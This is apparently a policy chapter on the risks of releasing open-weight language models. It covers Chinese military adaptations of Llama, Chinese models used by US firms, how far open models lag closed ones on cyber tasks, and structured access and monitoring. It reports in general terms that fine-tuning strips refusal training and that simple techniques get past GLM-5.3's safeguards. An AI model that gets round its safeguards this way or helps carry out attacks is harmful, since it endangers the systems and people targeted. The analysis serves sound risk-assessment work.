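Large language models, which write text and computer code, raise the same questions about release as vision models. The closest parallel to the vision cases is Meta's Llama family of language models. Meta began releasing them in 2023 under terms that barred military use, but researchers linked to China's military adapted them.

### What Chinese researchers built from Llama

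*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reviews papers by Chinese military, police and arms-industry researchers. The best-known project is ChatBIT, from the Academy of Military Sciences, a research institute of the People's Liberation Army. It answers questions on military subjects and helps analyse intelligence from public sources. Its developers started from a Llama model with 13 billion weights, about 500 times as many as ResNet-50.

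The model was more likely based on the first Llama than on Llama 2. Cheung writes that it was based on Llama 2, but cites Meta's February 2023 paper on the first Llama and gives the size of that version's training set, one trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Meta offered the first version only to researchers it had approved, but someone leaked the weights within about a week, so the Academy would not have needed Meta's approval.

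Chinese researchers often adapted Llama with a low-compute form of fine-tuning called LoRA. It freezes each table of original weights, *W*, and trains a small correction, *BA*, so the model uses *W* + *BA*. In a Llama of this size, a typical *W* has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26.2 million weights. If *B* has 5,120 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 5,120 columns, the engineer trains only 81,920 weights, or 0.3 per cent as many.

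The Academy's researchers reported that ChatBIT scored higher than Vicuna-13B, another model derived from Llama, on two standard measures, which count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. Training on military texts can therefore raise the scores without making the model a better analyst. In one example, ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not. The researchers considered ChatBIT ready to answer military questions and support operations, but there is no public record of anyone using it that way. It is at step 2 of the evidence scale, like the Chinese YOLO detectors for tanks and warships.

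Other projects were also experimental. Researchers at AVIC, a state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second program made moment-to-moment adjustments. In a simulation, this raised the jamming success score by about 25 to 31 per cent. Researchers at the arms maker NORINCO explored using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to control simulated forces in training exercises, and other researchers studied Llama for police work in the city of Yueqing. Cheung's article cites only studies and simulations, although it describes models as "deployed" for policing and electronic warfare.

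Cheung calls Llama's restrictions "paper tigers". They did not stop these researchers, though they may have deterred others without leaving any evidence. In November 2024, shortly after the first press reports about ChatBIT, Meta announced that American defence and national security agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin could use Llama. Until then, the ban had probably hindered those contractors more than it hindered the Academy.

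### Chinese models in military tenders

The PLA soon had domestic alternatives to Llama. Probasco and colleagues found that some of its requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 were for deploying Chinese language models, including DeepSeek's. One request was for a language model to gather information online about people the PLA might try to influence. Another was for one to monitor the internet for early signs of an infectious disease outbreak.

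These tenders show that the army asked for DeepSeek models, but they don't prove that it uses them. Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for trials. Probasco and colleagues did not try to measure how many led to working systems.

Even so, a better-enforced Llama licence would now deny the PLA very little. Probasco and colleagues focus on hardware instead, warning against relaxing export controls because the PLA also sought advanced chips designed by Nvidia and AMD, and DeepSeek had trained its models on American chips. Chips are physical products, so sellers can at least refuse to ship them, although the Jetson modules in Russian drones show that such controls often fail.

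### Chinese models in American companies

American firms also use Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on this use. Their Republican chairs concluded that it was already widespread but hard to track, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

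The investigators asked three companies for documents and briefings. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, embedded in a larger system, could take six months. The third company was Anysphere, developer of the coding tool Cursor. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the three companies' uses.

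Airbnb's and DoorDash's use of Chinese models is documented (step 3). The public record almost never contains this kind of evidence for vision backbones. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed an agreement with one, so spending records would not have revealed the use. Hugging Face's family trees would not have revealed it either, unless the companies had uploaded their versions. Congress found out by asking, and a similar inquiry could establish which face recognition models police suppliers use. That would be more informative than another count of citations.

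The chairs compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. The comparison fits the cost of switching better than the risk of spying. Equipment may send data to its maker, but Airbnb runs its models on American servers, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. The remaining concerns are hidden flaws, political bias and dependence on developers who may change their terms. Some newer Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement.

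The models are also popular outside these three companies. The News' *China’s open source dominance threatens US AI lead* reports that a congressional advisory body found that Chinese models lead the worldwide usage rankings on Hugging Face and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's API handled at the end of March.

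### The cost of a substitute and the delay before one appears

Meta reported in 2024 that its largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million processor-hours to train, roughly 145 times as many as OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14, and on faster processors. Volunteers would struggle to find a sponsor for that much computing. Even so, substitutes for frontier language models take a few months to appear, less than the 20 months outsiders needed to match CLIP's ViT-L/14.

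*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated the lag for attacks on computer systems in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

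| Estimate | What it covers | Open-weight model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Benchmark scores | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Benchmark scores | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Barry, 2026 | Index of cyber tests | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated attacks on whole networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
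| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber tests | Leading models of that period | 6–10 months |

The delay depends on the task. British and American government testers tested Kimi K3, an earlier Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent on this test and that Kimi K3 could not complete the hardest levels. A company summarising documents may therefore have an adequate open substitute long before an attacker does.

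Open models have kept up despite the cost partly because large companies train them, some with state investors and subsidised computing. The House committees also say that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and imitate their abilities. If so, hosted access protects a model's weights better than its abilities. Some open models would also depend on closed ones, and their progress could slow if hosts got better at detecting such accounts.

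The high cost of training gives restrictions on frontier models one advantage that they lacked in vision. Hundreds of laboratories can train a face recognition network, so one laboratory's refusal to release its weights has little effect, but only a few companies can train a model near the frontier, and volunteers could not easily replace them if they all stopped publishing weights. The committees note that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. That could reduce the supply of open models far more than a change to Meta's DINOv3 licence would.

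### Adaptation, safeguards and computing power

A vision backbone is of little use for harm until someone adapts it, as the Berkeley team did when it trained YOLOv8 on pictures of warships. Some harmful uses of a frontier language model need no adaptation. GLM-5.2 completed roughly 11 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack on a company network without any special training for the task. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack.

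The developer of a language model can respond to this by training it to refuse harmful requests. Vision backbones have no comparable safeguard. ArcFace, for example, compares any two faces, whatever the user's purpose. However, Bengio and colleagues report that users can undo refusal training by fine-tuning the model on a small amount of data, and the safeguards on recent open models offered little resistance in AISI's tests. Safeguards can also weaken when a company fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose.

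Leaving dangerous material out of the training data lasts longer, because fine-tuning cannot easily recover what the model never learned. It is similar to releasing a detector trained without images of warships. Someone can still supply the missing information later, however, and the approach works poorly when the dangerous skill is also useful. For example, customers pay for models that are good at analyzing software, and the same skill helps attackers find its weaknesses.

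Frontier models can also require far more hardware than vision backbones. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Holding it in memory would require at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes each, whereas ResNet-50 runs on a laptop. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the risk of misuse from the largest models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because others lack the hardware and expertise to run and modify them.

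That protection is weaker than it looks, because people can rent access to an open model. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at its simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models it tested. The host renting out access could check customers and watch for abuse, which nobody can do with a face-swapping program on a home computer. But an attacker can choose a careless host, or rent bare servers, whose provider sees little more of a customer's activity than Microsoft saw of Unit 8200's files.

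### Harm from a single misuse or from wide deployment

Most of the harm from face recognition comes from using it at scale. One person identifying one stranger may do serious damage, but mass surveillance requires thousands of cameras, a large collection of photographs and an organisation to run them. A restriction that deters nine out of ten buyers prevents much of that harm, even if the tenth ignores it. Cities and courts also have time to notice what the tenth buyer is doing.

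The same restriction achieves much less against a harm that needs only one success. Suppose 1,000 people would try to use a model for a catastrophic attack, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent. If a restriction stops 900 of them, the chance is still 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The real figure might be higher, because the people who get past the restriction are likely to be more determined and more skilled than those who give up.

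Frontier language models can cause harm both through deliberate misuse and through widespread dependence on them. The House committees cite public reports that a single attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, using an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. No licence would have prevented this. Airbnb's use is an example of dependence, where a flaw in a popular model would matter because so many customers and products rely on it. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, makes a similar distinction between the Chinese government's direct use of AI systems and the dependence that grows as those systems spread, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

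Drone targeting falls between harms that require wide deployment and harms that a single misuse can cause, since one drone can kill but an army needs thousands. The history of vision models is therefore a better guide to the first kind of harm from language models than to the second. It includes no case in which one person with a released backbone could have caused a disaster on the scale people fear from a cyber or biological attack.

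### Marginal risk, structured access and openness

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that analysts should measure an open model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people can already do with closed models and existing tools such as web search. Analysts should name a specific threat and establish how serious it already is and how well existing defences work, before asking what the open model changes and how easily people could defend against that change. At the time, they judged the added risk low for automatically finding software vulnerabilities and considerable for non-consensual sexual images.

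The vision cases support this approach, since refusing DINOv3 to an army that already has DINOv2 removes little risk. But the answer can change quickly. GLM-5.3 can build complete cyber attacks on its own, which no publicly available tool could do in 2024, so the earlier judgement about vulnerabilities is no longer sufficient.

The baseline also moves with each release. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 5 per cent, each looks acceptable on its own, but together they raise it by 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). For this reason, Tse and colleagues advise developers to review the cumulative trend. CNAS goes further and argues for assessing risk in absolute terms, by looking at what Chinese systems can do and "not just how far behind they are". Defenders of the marginal approach can reply that an absolute measure would also count abilities that attackers already get from other sources,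 which withholding one more model would not remove.

In 2022, Toby Shevlane proposed an alternative called structured access, a form of hosted access whose interface limits what people can do with a model and how far they can modify or copy it. It aims to make safe uses widely available without also enabling dangerous ones. Researchers who need to look inside the model can get deeper access under supervision. Refusals to provide hosted face recognition show that hosts can control how their models are used, but also that customers can avoid this control if they have another supplier.

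The best support for structured access comes from a recent case. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyber attacks from start to finish, and gave only selected defenders access. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic says that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had comparable abilities about five months after the announcement. Anthropic sells competing models and has an interest in this comparison, but the US government's testing centre called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

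The restriction lasted only months, much less than the delay between CLIP and its open equivalent, but the time was more useful. Defenders can fix a vulnerability before an attacker gets a similar model, and the fix still works afterwards. Delaying ArcFace by a few months would have left everyone just as recognisable, because people cannot change their faces. How much a temporary restriction achieves therefore depends on whether anyone can use the time to reduce the harm, and whether they do, since even finding 10,000 vulnerabilities helps only if defenders then fix them.

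Supporters of openness argue that with the weights, outside researchers can check a developer's claims and study how a model works internally, which a hosted interface rarely permits. Hospitals and governments can keep sensitive data on their own computers, and speakers of less common languages can adapt a model when its developer has no commercial reason to do so. A hosting company can change or withdraw a model that customers rely on, as Microsoft did when it removed functions from its face service, but nobody can take back a downloaded copy. Supporters also argue that open release spreads power beyond the few companies that can afford to train these models.

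Many of those benefits have appeared in vision, where medical researchers fine-tuned Segment Anything and environmental groups mapped the world's forests with DINO. Open weights help defenders too, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can be used to secure systems as well as attack them. People who disagree about release mostly accept both the benefits and the risks, but they differ over how much harm the most dangerous uses could do and whether keeping a model closed would prevent those uses.

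### Monitoring after release

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published their framework for managing these risks, developed jointly by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), which makes GLM-5.3. They treat release as irreversible, whereas a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later. They advise developers to test what a skilled and well-funded attacker could turn the model into, and therefore recommend lower danger thresholds for open models than for hosted ones.

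Developers cannot observe how people use downloaded weights, so the framework suggests indirect signals. A developer can look at how customers abuse a similar hosted model, examine derivatives that people publish, and share incident reports with other companies. It can also hide identifying marks in the weights or the model's outputs. According to the framework, these methods still leave a large gap in monitoring, and people can remove the marks with some effort.

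These signals will often miss the users who matter most. Someone who expects a host to report abuse will download the weights, and an army will not publish its derivatives or let examiners check them for marks. Shared incident reports look more promising because they start from the harm rather than the model. The use of a DeepSeek model in the South Korean bank attacks came to light through a criminal investigation.

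The framework gives more responsibility to sites such as Hugging Face and to companies that host models, which could verify their customers and watch for misuse. These checks would be more effective for frontier models than for vision backbones, because fewer people can run a trillion-weight model without a host. They would have little effect on a government with its own data centre.

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of careful staged release. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other customers then got access through an API, and Z.AI published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Anthropic's researchers later found that simple techniques usually got past the published model's safeguards. Z.AI helped write Tse and colleagues' framework, and Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so neither is a neutral judge. The two accounts are compatible, however.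 As with CLIP, the staged release gave outsiders time to examine the model, but the developer still gave up control of the final version.
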